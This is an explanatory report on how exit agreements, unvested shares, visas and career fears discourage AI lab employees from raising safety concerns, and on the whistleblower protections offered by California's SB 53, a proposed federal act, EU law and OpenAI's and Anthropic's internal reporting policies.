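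The secrecy made it hard to know what a former employee's silence meant. William Saunders, who later compared OpenAI to the Titanic, answered "no comment" when asked why he had left in February 2024. Whatever his reason for waiting to criticize the company, a count of its critics that March would not have included him.

Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision, in a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. According to Gizmodo, Vox then obtained documents containing such terms that Altman and other executives had signed. Altman may have signed without reading the terms closely. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, stated in a 2025 court declaration that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew. Markov had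 by then joined Anthropic, a competitor, and the lawsuit was brought by Elon Musk, who owns another. Working for a competitor may have made it easier for Markov to speak, but it is also a reason to treat his claim with caution.

On 23 May 2024 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested shares and never would, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and apologised. NBC Los Angeles reported that it also released former staff from the clause unless it was mutual, meaning the company had promised not to criticise them either. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that "a majority" were released. Outsiders don't know how many people the exception still covers, and those people may not be free to complain about it. The memo did not end anyone's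 duty of confidentiality.

Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned in April without signing. He expected to lose shares as a result, which Time valued at about $2 million and he estimated made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. If OpenAI has kept its later promise, he did not lose them, but he could not have known that when he refused. A colleague who shared his opinion of the company but was less willing to take a financial risk might well have signed.

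### Shares that staff do not own yet or cannot sell yet

Vesting also gives employees a reason to delay resigning. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the race between labs. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had worked there for four months and that his shares would have begun to vest after six. He said he had nothing left to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, which could give him a motive to damage Anthropic, but that motive doesn't convincingly explain his statement because he criticised both companies.

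Coxon, whose resignation post drew more than 115 million views, also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he feared that pressure to race would later lead companies to skip steps in oversight.

People who own shares outright may still be unable to sell them. When Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026, he had about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until the company had gone public and a further waiting period, the lockup, had ended. The shares gave him a reason to keep quiet, and so did his new company, which hoped to sell training data to the leading labs. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he still said publicly that those labs were overvalued, though his criticism was about money rather than safety.

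Owning shares probably discourages criticism much less than the threat of losing them, which OpenAI has withdrawn. If Ho's remarks lowered the value of his shares by 1%, he would lose $7,000, whereas under the old exit terms a critic with the same shares could have lost the full $700,000. The difference is smaller at a startup, where one engineer's public complaint might scare off the next investor and make everyone's shares worthless, including those of friends at the company.

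### Visas and the next job

Many researchers at American developers come from abroad. A worker on an H-1B visa, the usual one for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. This probably has some effect on who objects, but the well-known public accounts do not discuss it and nobody seems to have measured it, so the size of the effect is unknown.

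There is better evidence that people worry about their careers. In June 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues wrote in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that some of them feared retaliation because of what had happened to others in the industry. Thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs signed the letter, six anonymously. All four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, compared with two of the seven who had left. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, the only other current employee, signed openly.

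Competition can make staff either less or more afraid to criticise their employer. A researcher whom rivals want to hire risks less by speaking out. Jan Leike, for example, criticised OpenAI and then joined Anthropic. Staff with less sought-after skills don't have this protection. When a company does well against its rivals, its shares also become more valuable, so staff who could lose their shares have more to fear.

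### What the Right to Warn letter asked for

Hilton and colleagues argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it deals mainly with illegal conduct, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. A company that halves its testing time may break no law. They asked AI companies to accept four principles. OpenAI has since adopted parts of them, as its exit terms and OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) show:

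| What the letter asked for | OpenAI's position by January 2026 |
|---|---|
| No ban on criticism about risks and no threat to vested shares | Clause gone from standard exit papers; mutual clauses remain |
| An anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Anonymous line run by OpenAI's compliance staff, who may alert a board committee; staff may contact regulators; no independent body |
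| Freedom to raise concerns in public while protecting trade secrets | No general promise |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks once other routes have failed | No general promise; EU law may protect it in limited cases |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 also ruled out non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. The companies have thus done the most to change contracts and the least to let staff publish the evidence outsiders would need to judge whether a complaint is correct.

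### What ten resignations can tell the public

Suppose a developer employs 100 safety staff, of whom 30 think its review is inadequate and 70 think it is adequate. Ten of the 30 critics resign and publicly explain why. The other 20 stay silent, and so do the 70, since satisfied staff seldom have a reason to make a public statement. The public therefore hears only criticism, although most of the staff think the review is adequate.

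Counting public resignations gives very little indication of how many staff share a concern. A company with ten critics who all speak would have ten resignations, and so would a company with 80 critics of whom one in eight speaks. Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If a company with 30 critics drops a non-disparagement agreement and the share who speak rises from a tenth to a third, public resignations go from three to ten while opinion inside stays the same. A rise in criticism of OpenAI after May 2024 could therefore mean that its review got worse or that people had become freer to describe it. A soaring share price could also keep critics quiet while review gets worse.

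Knowing that 30 of 100 staff were critics would not settle whether they were right. The 70 who were satisfied may have gradually come to accept shortcuts as normal, or the 30 critics may all have relied on the same mistaken rumour. If only five people saw the test that managers supposedly cut short, what they saw matters more than what the other 95 think. An anonymous survey of all staff could measure how widespread the concern is, but finding out whether it is justified would require records of the tests.

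Current staff do sometimes speak out. Nolan reports that two senior Anthropic researchers backed parts of Coxon's warning, and that one of them, Samuel Marks, added that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they are. His remark is a rare hint of what current staff think, but he was describing concern about AI in general, which Anthropic's executives also express. An employee takes a much larger risk by saying that a named manager skipped a particular test.

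### Whom the law protects

| Law | Who can use it | Which concerns count | Staff of smaller developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the most serious incidents | Catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Only if the firm trains a model above the computing threshold |
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees | Breaches of law | Yes |
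| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former AI employees | AI security vulnerabilities and AI violations | Apparently, if Congress passes it |
| EU whistleblower directive | Current and former staff, applicants, contractors and others | Breaches of EU law that the directive covers | Yes |

The first of these laws, the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), is the most specific to AI. It bars a frontier developer from punishing or contractually silencing a covered employee who reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously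 injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model that escapes control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

Much of ethics review falls outside this definition. An employee who finds that a hiring model discriminates, or that a chatbot harms lonely teenagers, would have to rely on the general law and show reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken some other rule. This part of the act also does not protect disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators. OpenAI's dispute with the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026 was partly over their contacts with such outsiders, which this part of the act would not have protected.

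The act protects staff better when a company breaks its own safety promises. Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a covered employee can report that managers dropped a promised test to match a rival's launch, even if no catastrophe seems likely. In court, an employee who was punished after reporting needs to show only that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report. Luskin (2025) criticised the act's whistleblower provisions overall but welcomed the secure channel for reports and the duty to remind employees of their rights.

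From 2027, California's Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of these reports, without names or trade secrets. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. This protects the people who make them but also means the public will continue to learn most details from people who resign or leak.

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which went to a committee. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026) showed no further action by June 2026. The bill would let staff warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and workers whose company punished them for it could get back their jobs and twice their lost pay. In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the senator's office said that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage such reports.

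European law, unlike the Californian act, gives staff limited protection for going to the press. OpenAI explains to its staff that this protection can apply if the authorities failed to act in time, if the public faces imminent danger, or if an official report would probably lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. In November 2025, the European Commission opened an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act. Companies with fewer than 50 workers generally do not have to set up an internal reporting channel, but their employees can still go to the authorities.

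### Reporting channels inside companies

OpenAI was the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024. Anthropic published a partial one in December 2025, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin group that campaigns for such policies. AIWI found that Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published nothing or only fragments. When questioned for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said that it had a policy but kept it private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer.

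OpenAI's policy covers contractors and interns as well as employees, and its definition of a safety concern is far wider than California's. It includes biased outputs, privacy violations and gaps in the launch process, so ethics reviewers can use the policy too. When someone raises a safety concern, compliance staff check whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and they may refer the concern to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. The company does not formally investigate these concerns, as it does misconduct, which includes leaking to the media and deliberately breaching its safety policies. OpenAI reasons that people can disagree about safety in good faith, which is true. But an employee who believes that executives knowingly accepted too much risk may learn only that those executives were the right people to make the decision.

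Anthropic's published reporting policy covers suspected breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and other internal policies deal with other misconduct. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if they concern that officer. Employees could use this channel to expose a broken promise. But when Anthropic loosened its promise to pause, in February 2026, an employee who thought the change was wrong would have had no breach to report.

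Reporting a concern internally can also expose staff to retaliation, because the company then knows about the report. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95% of those in the SEC's documented retaliation cases. If both figures described the same population, people who reported internally first would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as the rest, but they describe different groups, in finance rather than AI, so the true ratio could be much smaller.

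The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws that would strengthen these protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. It also reported that one unnamed company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign. The concern about trade secrets is reasonable when rivals would copy a leaked design, but it is a weaker argument against confidential reports to a regulator.

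Under SB 53, only the large developers that must publish a safety framework also have to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who reported. A startup that builds on another company's model is outside the act, so its staff have to rely on general employment law. Even a startup that bought the same reporting software as Anthropic could not offer much anonymity if only two people had run the test that a report was about.
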